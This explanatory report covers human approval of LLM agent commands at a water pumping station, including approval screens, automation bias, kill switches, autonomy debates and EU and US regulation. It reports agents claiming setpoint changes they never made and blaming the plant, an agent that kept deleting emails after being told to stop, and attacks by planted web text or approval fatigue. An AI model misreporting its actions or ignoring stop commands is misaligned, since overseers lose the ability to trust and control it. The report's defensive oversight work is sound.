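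Emergency repairs are harder to cover because a technician who replaces a transmitter at 3 a.m. may not fill in the form until the next day, or may forget. The utility can ask technicians to suspend the agent's proposals for a station before they start work there, just as they isolate a pump before opening it. Proposals should resume only after someone has compared the new transmitter's reading with a measurement taken at the tank.

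The same procedure should cover suppliers' updates and changes to the agent itself. The utility should turn off automatic updates for the agent's tools and use its contracts to require suppliers to give notice of new versions. A new model or an edited prompt can change how the agent interprets an unchanged tag, so these changes also need a review and a retest.

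## What makes human review of a proposed command effective?

A command checker can refuse a command that breaks a rule, but a human reviewer must judge whether a permitted command is a good idea. An operator can do this badly even when the software ties each approval to one exact command.

The operator needs the authority to refuse a command without first asking a manager. They need to know the station well enough to judge how long the tank will last and why V-1 must close slowly. They also need enough time to review the command, and readings that didn't pass through the agent. Refusing must take no more effort than approving and must leave the plant in a safe state.

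A good reviewer also knows things that aren't in the agent's data. *A Multi-step and Resilient Predictive Q-learning Algorithm for IoT* (Grammatopoulou, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2020) combines leak records from Arlington County, Virginia, with a hypothetical scenario in which hospitals there report many children with stomach illness. Full water tests take at least a day. Until the results arrive, only the operators know which neighbourhoods are under suspicion, so they tell the algorithm to route water around them. The operators' input was randomly generated, so the study illustrates the need for such knowledge but doesn't test anyone's judgement.

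### An approval screen for stopping P-1

Many existing approval prompts would give an operator very little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, 105 of which involved user review. In 31 reports, the prompt gave too little information, typically showing a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking.

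At a pumping station, a reviewer might see only "Stop P-1?" and two buttons. Whether stopping the pump is safe depends on the state of the tank, which the command doesn't mention. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that, for agents in general, an action may not contain the information needed to judge it.

Suppose the agent detects rising vibration on Riverside's P-1 and proposes stopping the pump. The operator could see this screen:

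| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Command | Slow `RIVERSIDE.P-1` to a stop over 60 seconds and hold it off |
| Live readings from SCADA, 12 seconds old | Tank 70%, inflow 60 L/s, outflow 30 L/s, V-1 open, P-2 off but available |
| Sensor check | Level rising 0.6 points a minute, which matches the flow meters |
| If you approve | Tank at 40% in 50 minutes and empty in 1 hour 57 minutes, unless P-2 starts |
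| If you refuse | The PLC stops P-1 at 90%, in about 33 minutes |
| Way back | Start P-2, or restart P-1 if its bearing still turns |
| Changes already made in this task | None, according to the checker's log |
| Agent's reason, not verified | "Vibration suggests a failing bearing" |
| Expiry | 5 minutes, after which the command lapses |
| Choices | Approve, refuse, change |

Ordinary code should fetch the readings and calculate the predictions, so that nothing the agent writes can alter them. SCADA readings can still be wrong, so the screen compares the level with the flow meter readings. It shows the agent's reason after the plant data because an operator who reads a confident explanation first may look only for readings that support it.

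The line about refusing is easy to leave out, but here it could change the decision. If the operator refuses, the PLC will still stop the pump in about 33 minutes, and the tank will then hold enough water for two and a half hours, compared with just under two if the pump stopped now. Someone who knows the pump should judge whether the bearing can last that long.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, recommends showing whether an action can be undone. A pump stop usually can be undone, but a seized bearing would prevent a restart, so recovery depends mainly on P-2. The "change" option has a precedent in an Amazon product for building agents, which can hand a proposed action to a person to modify before it runs (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). At Riverside, the operator might postpone the stop,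 and the checker would treat the postponed stop as a new command.

### When the agent reports changes it never made

The screen takes the list of earlier changes from the checker's log because agents can't be trusted to report them accurately. In at least four of the 14 live runs at the air-handling plant, Joo and Kim found that the agent described setpoint changes it had never made. In the run where it reported five changes over 3 hours and 10 minutes without issuing a command, it twice detected that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant.

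Joo and Kim also checked each run's factual claims against the prompt and tool results from the same turn. With the open-weight model GLM-5.2, 24% to 68% of the claims in a run had no support. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data in every turn, the share was 4% to 19%. In two GLM-5.2 runs, the test program put current readings into every prompt and asked again when the model answered without calling a tool. The share was 31% to 38% in those runs, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs without this help. A better model and a better test program both seem to reduce unsupported claims, but neither eliminated them.

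A false report can undermine a review even if the proposed command is clear. Suppose the agent writes, "I lowered P-1 to 90% at 14:00 and the vibration has not improved, so the pump should stop." If the speed never changed, slowing the pump might still work and there is no case yet for stopping it. An operator who reads only the agent's message can't tell that the speed never changed. Nor can the operator confirm from the message alone that an approved stop was carried out, because the agent may report a stop that never happened.

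### Do people catch wrong proposals?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

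A missing alert can also mislead people. In the experiment described in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than when they had no such software. At a pumping station, an operator might assume that P-1 is healthy because the agent hasn't mentioned it.

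Other studies found less bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested members of the US public and cadets at the West Point military academy on an identification task. The public switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they switched to wrong advice. At a utility, that error could cut off the town's water if the tank is at 22.5% and a distrustful reviewer refuses the agent's correct proposal to start P-1. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did familiar work. Plant operators should therefore be less prone to it, though the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task.

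The effort needed to reject a command also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. An approval screen that asks for a written justification only when the operator refuses would therefore encourage approval.

Two recent experiments directly tested human approval of an agent's actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

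| How participants controlled the agent | Prompts per person | Out-of-task actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| They decided on every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| They decided on actions that a model had flagged | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| They set rules in advance, mostly "ask me" | 10.9 | 66.8% |

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. The last row isn't fully comparable, because participants who had chosen "never" for a type of action were not asked about it again. Even so, a utility can't assume that halving the number of proposals will lead its operators to catch more errors. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling in control, so operators' confidence in a review process is poor evidence that it works.

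The other experiment is reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. While 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt partway through with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify a product that replaces most human approvals. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

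None of these participants was running a waterworks. A trained operator who will have to deal with the empty tank probably pays closer attention than a paid tester, but the decline after many prompts could easily affect operators too.

### Twenty proposals a day or two hundred

Control rooms have faced a similar problem with alarms for decades. Two widely used documents on alarm management, the standard ISA-18.2 and the guide EEMUA 191, treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator as acceptable. That is roughly 150 a day, and about twice as many is considered the most a person can manage. These limits are for alarms, and a proposal usually takes more thought. The following comparison assumes three minutes for each review and two 12-hour shifts a day:

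| | 20 proposals a day | 200 proposals a day |
|---|---|---|
| Average interval | 72 minutes | About 7 minutes |
| Proposals per shift | 10 | 100 |
| Review time per shift | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Compared with 150 alarms a day | 13% | 133% |

An operator who receives 20 proposals has time for other work, but 200 exceed the acceptable alarm rate even without any real alarms, and half of each shift's proposals come after the operator has handled 50. The operator can keep up only by spending less time on each one. Participants in Yan's first group spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. At that pace, 100 proposals take only 13 minutes, but 8 seconds isn't enough time to read the screen for P-1.

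A utility should limit how many proposals the agent can make per shift and suspend its proposals when it reaches the limit. A sudden rise in proposals may mean that a sensor has failed or that someone is deliberately wearing the operator down. The Singapore Consensus mentions attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them.

Grouping related commands into one plan also reduces the number of decisions. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Proposals that can wait, such as a small change to a starting level, can go to a daily meeting with the maintenance staff.

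### Thirty-seven minutes and four seconds

An operator can take time to review a proposed command before approving it, but if they approve a wrong one, they have only until the hazard develops to correct it.

| Wrong command | Time until harm | Can an operator still correct it? | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop P-1 with the tank at 22.5% | 37 minutes | Yes, if someone is watching | Review, low-level alarm |
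| Keep P-1 running with the tank at 90% | 17 minutes | Only from the control room | Review, high-level switch that stops the pump |
| Start P-1 on an empty well | Minutes | Not reliably | Float switch |
| Close V-1 in 3 seconds | Under 4 seconds | No | Slow gearing |

An alarm that needs human review can use up nearly all of a 37-minute response window. Suppose P-1 has stopped with the tank at 22.5%, and the agent checks the plant every ten minutes. The agent may take 10 minutes to detect the stop and propose starting the standby pump. An operator at home may then need 15 minutes to wake up and log in and 5 minutes to review the proposal, and the pump may take another 5 minutes to start. This totals 35 minutes, leaving 2 to spare. The PLC should start the standby pump automatically when the tank level is low, without waiting for an agent and a person.

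The surge from V-1 ends in about half the time Yan's participants spent on one decision, so the operator can prevent it only by noticing the 3-second closing time on the screen and refusing the command. Human review can therefore protect against hazards that develop over tens of minutes, provided someone is available. Faster hazards need an interlock or a physical limit that works even when the operator approves the wrong command.

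### Stopping the agent and everything it has started

An operator also needs to be able to stop the agent halfway through a task. The stop control should be outside the conversation, because the agent may ignore a typed instruction to stop. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent began deleting her emails, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and kept going when she told it to stop. The control should act on the checker, because the checker holds the only login that can write to the PLC.

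Suppose an operator stops the bearing task at 15:00. A speed change is waiting in the checker's queue, and the agent has asked a scheduling agent to plan tonight's pumping. The agent has also set a timer, which the operator approved as part of the original plan, to return P-1 to full speed at 18:00. If the stop button only ends the conversation, all three remain active, and P-1 speeds up again at 18:00 despite its failing bearing.

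Every queued, delegated or scheduled action should carry the identifier of the original task. When the operator presses stop, the checker marks that identifier as stopped, cancels its approvals and credentials, and refuses any later command that carries it. The title of Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* (2026) shows that the water industry is discussing this issue.

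OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for its own research models. According to The Indian Express article *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, each request to a model carries a job number, and a central service called Control Room denies requests from stopped jobs. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to work because the system temporarily stores permissions to cope with heavy traffic. In that time, the example tank would lose only about 0.35 percentage points, which is harmless, but V-1 could close several times. A pumping station's checker handles so few commands that it can avoid this delay by looking up the permission before every write.

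Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of a payment instruction that continues through another system after the agent that sent it has stopped. If a command to close V-1 has already reached the PLC, the valve will keep moving. The stop screen should list every change the checker has written during the task and let the operator decide which ones to reverse. Automatic reversal could be dangerous because it might restart a pump that a technician is working on.

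A utility can test this with a drill. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky suggests withdrawing an agent's permission halfway through several harmless simulated changes. Staff then check independently whether the queued and delegated tasks stopped, the credentials no longer work and the logs are complete. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* adds that the drill should include several agents working together. At Riverside, that means stopping the diagnostic agent while the scheduling agent is still working on its request.

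### One operator on call

Large control rooms have someone at a screen all day, but a small utility may have only one operator on call, who is also repairing a pipe. Grammatopoulou and colleagues note that water operators are often busy with other duties, such as supporting maintenance. An operator who receives a proposed command on a phone during a repair has the authority to approve or reject it, but probably lacks the time and information to evaluate it.

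A utility that does not always have a reviewer at a SCADA screen should let the agent propose commands only when one is there. At other times, the agent can send a diagnosis, and the operator can decide whether to log in. If nobody responds to a proposed command, it should lapse and the PLC should continue with its ordinary program. A neighbouring utility could provide a second reviewer, but only if that person knows the station and has formal authority to operate it.

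Small crews also need to be able to work without the agent. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* describes a November 2023 attack on a booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, after which operators took the affected controller offline and ran the station by hand. An operator who has spent years approving an agent's proposals may find this harder. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* explains that people can start to rely on the automated answer instead of searching for one themselves, and that a fluent recommendation from an LLM makes them less likely to think of another explanation. It is unknown how quickly water operators would lose skill in this way.

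Regular practice is a sensible precaution. In some cases, operators can write down their own diagnosis before opening the agent's. They can also run the station by hand a few times a year, timing how long it takes from a phone call to the person on duty until P-1 is running from its local panel. If this takes an hour, a low-level alarm at 25% is too late, because the tank empties from that level in 42 minutes. The alarm would have to sound at 36% or higher. This would cause few false alarms, because the PLC should already have started the pump at 40%.

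## Should an agent ever act without review, and what do the rules say?

A utility with one operator on call can't review commands around the clock, so it may be tempted to let the agent act when nobody answers. Some engineers would give LLMs no role in control. Others would let an LLM propose commands for a person to approve, and a few researchers would let it act alone within fixed limits. These views roughly match the authority levels A0, A1 and A2 in ADMITBench.

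### Keeping LLMs out of control

The PLC already keeps the tank between its start and stop levels predictably, without an agent. An LLM is most useful for explaining why a reading looks wrong, which the PLC can't do. It can do this from a copy of the plant's data, so the utility doesn't need to maintain a command checker, give the agent write credentials that could be misused, or tire the operator with approval requests.

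The guidance that CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies published in December 2025 partly supports this view. Its table of AI uses puts predictive models mainly at Purdue levels 0 to 3, close to the equipment. It places LLMs at the business levels, 4 and 5, where they might work on data exported from the plant. The agencies also advise owners to check whether an established technology would meet the need before choosing AI.

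The agencies' firmest statement is that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because they can invent plausible but false information. OT stands for operational technology, and "safety" in the document always means physical safety.

This wording excludes more than it seems to, because the same pump command can be routine or a safety decision depending on the state of the plant. Slowing P-1 to spare its bearing is routine maintenance when the tank is 70% full and demand is normal, but it could leave firefighters without water if they have just opened the hydrants. An agent allowed to make only routine decisions would first have to judge whether a decision was routine, and that judgement is itself a safety decision.

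An LLM that can't control equipment can still give bad advice. An operator who trusts a wrong recommendation can type the command into SCADA, and no command checker will test it.

### Letting people approve proposals

CISA and its partners don't forbid AI from taking part in control, but they advise owners to "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes control logic, they want points at which a person steps in. The plant should also be able to return to traditional automation or manual operation, with thresholds that trigger the switch when the AI performs badly. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from people and other machines.

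The main argument for this arrangement is that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, as the agencies state, and an operator can hardly take responsibility for a command that nobody saw before it ran.

Researchers who build LLM tools for water often take the same view. *EPANET-Agentic* (Wang, Fu and Savic, 2026) describes agents that set up and run simulations of water networks from plain-language requests. The tool doesn't operate a live network, but the researchers say safety-critical systems require a human in the loop. *Putting Large Language Models into Environmental Context*, a perspective on LLMs in environmental engineering, also calls for fail-safe strategies and human oversight as models move from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

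This position depends on reviewers refusing dangerous commands, but testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of them. A utility that relies on approval alone may therefore have less protection than it thinks.

The guidance is voluntary. Its disclaimer says it creates no requirements and doesn't override existing law, so a utility doesn't break any rule just by ignoring it.

### Letting an agent run storm pumps alone

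The case for letting agents act without review starts from the shortage of expert attention. In *Making waves*, Xu, Fan and colleagues argue that human supervision holds wastewater plants back because experts are few, systems are fragmented and staff react to problems late. If a reviewer approves nearly everything, review adds delay and little protection. On this view, fixed limits would provide most of the protection.

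The most relevant test so far comes from urban drainage. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rule-based to Agentic*, simulated a combined sewer system in eastern China, using recorded rainfall and a calibrated model of the real network. Combined sewers carry rainwater and sewage in the same pipes, so heavy rain can overload them and cause street flooding or spills of diluted sewage. The agents controlled seven pumps at two stations through ten rain events, all in simulation.

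Every ten minutes, one agent checked for official weather warnings and turned them into structured data, such as the area, period and expected rainfall. A second agent combined this with water levels, flows and written operating experience, then recommended whether to start pumping early and with which pumps. Nobody reviewed the recommendation. Fixed logic blocked it until an hour before the forecast rain, then applied it only if rain was increasing or water levels were already high. Otherwise the station's existing control continued.

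Tian and colleagues compared this with two other methods. The existing control starts each pump when the water in a storage tank reaches a set level. Model predictive control repeatedly simulates the next 30 minutes and searches for the best pump settings. They gave it perfect rainfall forecasts, complete knowledge of the network and unlimited computing time, to show roughly how well any controller could do. The volumes below are the sums of their results for the ten events.

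| Control method | Flooding and overflow | Reduction in each event |
|---|---|---|
| Existing level-based rules | 1,166,200 m³ | Baseline |
| LLM agents | 264,100 m³ | 69.1% to 90.6% |
| Idealised predictive control | 172,100 m³ | 78.9% to 95.3% |

In every event, the agents did better than the existing rules but worse than predictive control. The study's text gives 91.9% as the best result for predictive control, but its results table shows 95.3%. This form of predictive control took more than 1,000 seconds to choose each setting and had to choose one every 600 seconds, so it couldn't have run in real time.

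The overall reduction of about 77% is large, but the LLM may not have caused most of it. The existing rules respond only to water levels, so they start pumping after the rain has arrived. The agents had a warning of the rain and emptied storage beforehand. A simple program could do the same by lowering the pumps' starting levels whenever a severe warning is in force. Tian and colleagues didn't test such a program, so we can't tell from their results how much of the reduction came from the warning and how much from the LLM.

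Another of their findings makes the simpler explanation more likely. They tested four LLMs and found no statistically significant difference in performance, which they attribute to the strict workflow around the models. Ten events are too few to prove that the models are equally good, but if changing the model matters so little, ordinary code might replace it.

The study also leaves out much of what makes unreviewed control dangerous. Its score counts only flooding and overflow, so it would not penalize a strategy that wore out the pumps or overloaded the treatment works. Tian and colleagues report no run with a failed pump, a frozen level sensor or a false weather warning. The warnings come from public web pages, where an attacker could plant misleading text. Replacing words in the prompts with synonyms changed the results, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided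 by the mean) of 4.8% for the most consistent model. The reported response times, under 50 milliseconds, are surprisingly short for models that read thousands of words, so a utility should measure its own.

The fixed logic after the agent is a better safeguard than the one Gopali and colleagues used in their simulated tank study. They retrieved alarm thresholds, permitted equipment and prohibited actions from the plant's manual and put them in the LLM's prompt. Code checked the size and duration of each drain, but the list of prohibited actions was only text in the prompt, which the model might ignore.

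### Jordan's phased path to autonomous control

A utility could also limit the agent to advice at first and give it more authority as it gains experience. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (Fasha, Al-Maayta and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for Jordan, which loses about half its water to leaks, theft and faulty metering. In phase 1, the agent monitors the network and alerts operators. In phase 2, it recommends actions for operators to approve. In phase 3, it controls the network itself under human oversight, with functions such as `close_valve()` and `isolate_zone()`. Critical functions would still need approval, and the agent would not act when its confidence was below a set threshold.

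Only phase 1 exists so far. The researchers simulated a district of Amman with 1,164 junctions and ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on a local computer. They added a leak of 30.1 L/s. The average pressure didn't change, because two large reservoirs replaced the lost water, but the flow in 15 pipes shifted by more than 1 L/s. Ordinary Python code found these pipes and located the burst. The LLM then wrote a report for the operators, and the whole process took less than two minutes.

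The report shows why the move to phase 3 needs care. Its first recommendation was to isolate the affected zone immediately, and its fourth was to check the SCADA records in case the apparent burst was only instrument drift. An operator who reads the whole list can check the records first, but an agent that carried out the steps in order would cut off the district's water before finding out whether there was a leak.

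Fasha and colleagues list what has to happen before the system goes beyond phase 1. The utility must agree to the SCADA connection, someone must validate its cybersecurity, and autonomous control of a live network needs safety validation and regulatory approval. The functions that would operate valves, their interlocks and the link to SCADA have not been built yet. The list doesn't include a maximum error rate for the agent in phase 2, so a utility might move to phase 3 just because nothing had gone wrong yet. Many valves in Jordan are manual, so a person would still have to turn them.

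Their argument for speed uses the example of a burst that loses 10 L/s. A utility that isolates the burst after 15 minutes loses 9 m³ of water, compared with 144 m³ after four hours. Nearly all of this saving comes from noticing the burst early. If an operator took another 10 minutes to approve the isolation, the utility would lose another 6 m³. The saving therefore justifies phase 1 much more clearly than phase 3.

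### Can waiting for approval do harm in a storm?

Storms are the best argument against requiring approval, because water can rise faster than a person responds. Suppose a sewage station has an empty 900 m³ storm tank when the rain starts, and inflow exceeds what the running pump removes by 0.5 m³ a second, so the tank fills in 30 minutes. If it takes 35 minutes to detect the problem, reach the operator on call, get approval and start a second pump, the delay for review causes the station to spill 150 m³ of diluted sewage over 5 minutes.

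Conventional control can prevent this spill. A level switch can start the second pump when the tank is half full, without approval or an LLM. If that pump removes another 0.5 m³ a second, the level stops rising. An engineer reviewed the switch's rule when it went into the PLC, and it behaves the same way in every storm.

Advocates of autonomy can fairly reply that the drainage study already had such rules and they performed badly. Suppose the tank holds 400 m³ from earlier rain. That is below the switch's setting, so the rule leaves the water there. An agent that has read the weather warning would pump the water out in advance and gain more than 13 minutes of storage. Conventional control can substitute for the agent here only if the utility improves it.

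That improvement doesn't need an LLM with authority over the pumps. Chinese rainstorm warnings come in four colours with numerical definitions. A blue warning, for example, means at least 50 mm of rain in 12 hours, and a red one at least 100 mm in 3 hours. A program can read the colour and lower the pumps' starting levels. An LLM could help interpret the free text, for example by judging whether "central Anhui" includes this catchment, and a duty officer could confirm its answer.

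Forecasts also leave time for review. In Tian and colleagues' system, the agent's advice has no effect until an hour before the expected rain. If a warning arrives at least 95 minutes before the rain, the 35-minute approval in the example can finish before the advice takes effect. The operator could approve a storm plan that lists each pump, its starting condition and an expiry time. Unlike a general instruction to "handle the storm", this would still count as human review, because the operator would have decided on specific commands.

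Rules and plans won't cover every situation. For example, a pump may fail while the outfall is blocked and nobody answers the phone. An agent might respond better than the PLC's fixed program, but sensors are also most likely to mislead it in these situations, and nobody has tested an LLM agent on a real drainage system in such conditions. A utility that worries about them would do better to add a second pump, a backup level switch or more on-call staff. If simulations show that an agent handles a certain kind of storm well, an engineer can turn its behaviour into a PLC rule and test that rule.

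### When does the EU AI Act treat a water agent as high-risk?

Most duties in the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that Annex III, one list of these systems, includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of the water supply. The European Commission says this is because a failure could endanger people's lives and health and disrupt social and economic activity.

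An agent at a waterworks is therefore high-risk only if it is a safety component, a condition that McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, another law firm's commentary, calls a narrow gateway. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's introduction describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but aren't necessary for it to function. Its examples include systems for monitoring water pressure.

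Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose the provider intends for it. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, having a person approve the system's output doesn't take it out of the high-risk category. The classifications below are an interpretation of how these texts apply to the pumping station, and no court has confirmed them.

| Intended use of the agent | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
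|---|---|---|
| Explain vibration on P-1 to maintenance staff | No | Other alarms and interlocks protect the public |
| Provide the only warning of a low tank | Yes | Operators rely on it to protect the supply |
| Detect dangerous pressure and propose stopping P-1 | Yes | It has a safety function, even if a person approves |
| Adjust P-1's speed to save energy | Unclear | It has no safety function, but a failure could empty the tank |

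A purely diagnostic agent is probably outside the high-risk category as long as nobody depends on it for protection. But if a utility removes an old level alarm because it trusts the agent to notice the same problems, the agent has taken over a safety function, even if its software hasn't changed. A utility that gives a general-purpose LLM a high-risk purpose can also become its provider under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, with much heavier duties than a user has.

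A system on the Annex III list can avoid being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment, but the provider has to document why. The European Commission rules this exception out for its example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a data centre. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) offer further interpretation but are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

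### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

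The article doesn't require a person to approve each command. Its only rule about checking individual results applies to certain biometric systems, whose identifications two people must verify. An agent that acts alone could therefore comply if a competent person can watch it and step in effectively. For a valve that can burst a main in four seconds, a stop button would be too slow, so effective oversight would need a physical limit or approval beforehand. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

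None of this applies to water systems yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). High-risk AI built into products already covered by EU product-safety law has until 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

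Systems already on the market also have a grace period. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline, which the original Act set at 2 August 2030. A municipal waterworks should ask a lawyer whether it counts as a public authority, because the answer could change its deadline by more than two years.

### Rules for a fixed product and an agent that changes

The Act's focus on intended purpose suits a pressure monitor better than an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of the Act, argues that it regulates models and systems as if each had clearly identifiable risks. An agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions. Giving an agent a new tool can sharply increase the risk without changing the legal duties.

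At the pumping station, a supplier might sell an agent for "maintenance support", which is not high-risk. A year later, the utility adds a function that lets the agent write P-1's speed. The agent can now empty the tank, but its stated purpose is still maintenance. Under the Act, the utility would have to ask whether the purpose has changed. The utility can also require its own safety review whenever an agent gains a write path, which would be a more useful test.

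The debate has also reached water research journals. Tian and colleagues cite *Making waves: Emerging risks as regulatory mismatch meets automation*, an article in *Water Research* by Y.-Q. Wang and others. It concerns water treatment and LLM agents like OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate programs on its user's computer. "Making waves" is the journal's label for opinion pieces, and Xu and colleagues' argument about wastewater plants has the same label.

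### US water law

US federal water law has no provisions specific to LLM agents. The Safe Drinking Water Act, as amended in 2018, requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and prepare an emergency response plan. The assessment must cover electronic and automated systems, including their security, and the utility must review it every five years. A utility that connects an agent to its PLCs should include the agent in the assessment. The law doesn't require the utility to separate the agent from the pumps or to review the agent's commands.

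In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check the cybersecurity of operational technology during their regular inspections of water systems. Several states and water associations challenged the requirement in court, and the EPA withdrew it that October.

Letting an agent act without review may conflict with the rules on operator certification. The EPA's 1999 guidelines for state certification programmes require certification for everyone who makes process-control decisions about water quality or quantity that affect public health. Neither an LLM nor a PLC can hold a certificate, but a PLC follows rules that certified staff have approved, whereas an unreviewed agent chooses its own response. A state regulator could therefore conclude that the agent is making decisions reserved for a certified operator. A utility that plans to let an agent act alone should ask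 its regulator first.

The Clean Water Act makes a sewer utility liable for discharges that its permit doesn't allow, whether a person, a PLC or an agent was running the pumps.

### IEC 61511 and ISA/IEC 62443

Two families of industrial standards cover parts of the problem, but both are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. CISA and its partners also point out that existing AI standards were written mostly for office IT, and that AI may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure.

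IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems, the independent systems that bring a process to a safe state. It requires a hazard assessment, a reliability target for each safety function, separation from ordinary control and a procedure for managing changes. It doesn't require a person to approve ordinary control commands. The standard may be of little use at a station without a safety instrumented system.

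Its method can still show what an unreviewed agent would cost in safety. Suppose the tank's ordinary level control fails dangerously once in ten years, and a separate high-level switch fails to stop P-1 on 5% of the occasions when it is needed. The tank then overflows about once in 200 years:

0.1 failures a year × 0.05 = 0.005 overflows a year

If an agent that acts alone would also overfill the tank once every two years, the switch has to step in six times as often, and the tank overflows about once in 33 years. The switch is as reliable as before, but the agent has used up most of the safety margin. Under the standard, nobody may assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however well it has performed.

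ISA/IEC 62443 covers the cybersecurity of industrial control systems. A utility divides its plant into zones, controls the connections between them and sets a security level from 1 to 4 for each zone. The standard requires the system to identify people, software and devices and to limit what each may do, which supports giving an agent its own identity and narrow permissions. At level 4, the highest, which few utilities would choose for a small pumping station, the system must be able to require two people to approve actions that could seriously affect the process.

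Below it, an agent with a valid login and permission to move V-1 can close the valve without anyone's approval and still meet the standard. A utility that wants every command reviewed must require this in its own operating procedures and supplier contracts. CISA and its partners recommend that such contracts require explicit details of all AI features and let the operator switch them off.

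## How can an operator show that the boundary holds?

A utility's procedures can require human review of every command, but a regulator or town council may ask for proof that the equipment follows the rule. Engineers usually answer with a safety case, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It contains a claim that is either true or false, evidence made up of facts such as test results, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. Someone who doubts the conclusion can then point to the step they reject.

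### A safety case for Riverside

The main claim for the example station is "no output of the agent changes equipment at Riverside without human review". The argument has a sub-claim for each way this could be false. An output could bypass the command checker, or pass through it without a valid approval. It could also have a valid approval without any qualified person having thought about it. Finally, a later change to the plant or the software could open one of these routes after the tests.

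| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Write path: only the checker can turn the agent's output into a write | A trace of everything that reads the output, and failed write attempts from the agent's account | One successful write from that account, or a script that loads the agent's files into SCADA |
| Command checker: it writes only commands with a valid approval | Tests with bad messages and with the checker stopped | One write at the PLC that matches no approval |
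| Approvals: a qualified person decided on each specific command | Personal logins, review times, and the results of planted wrong proposals | A shared login, a reused approval, or operators who approve most of the planted errors |
| Change control: the other sub-claims stay true after changes | Change forms, schema fingerprints and repeated tests | A new tag, tool or PLC program that nobody reviewed while the agent was still making proposals |

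A planted proposal is a deliberately wrong one that the checker discards even if the operator approves it.

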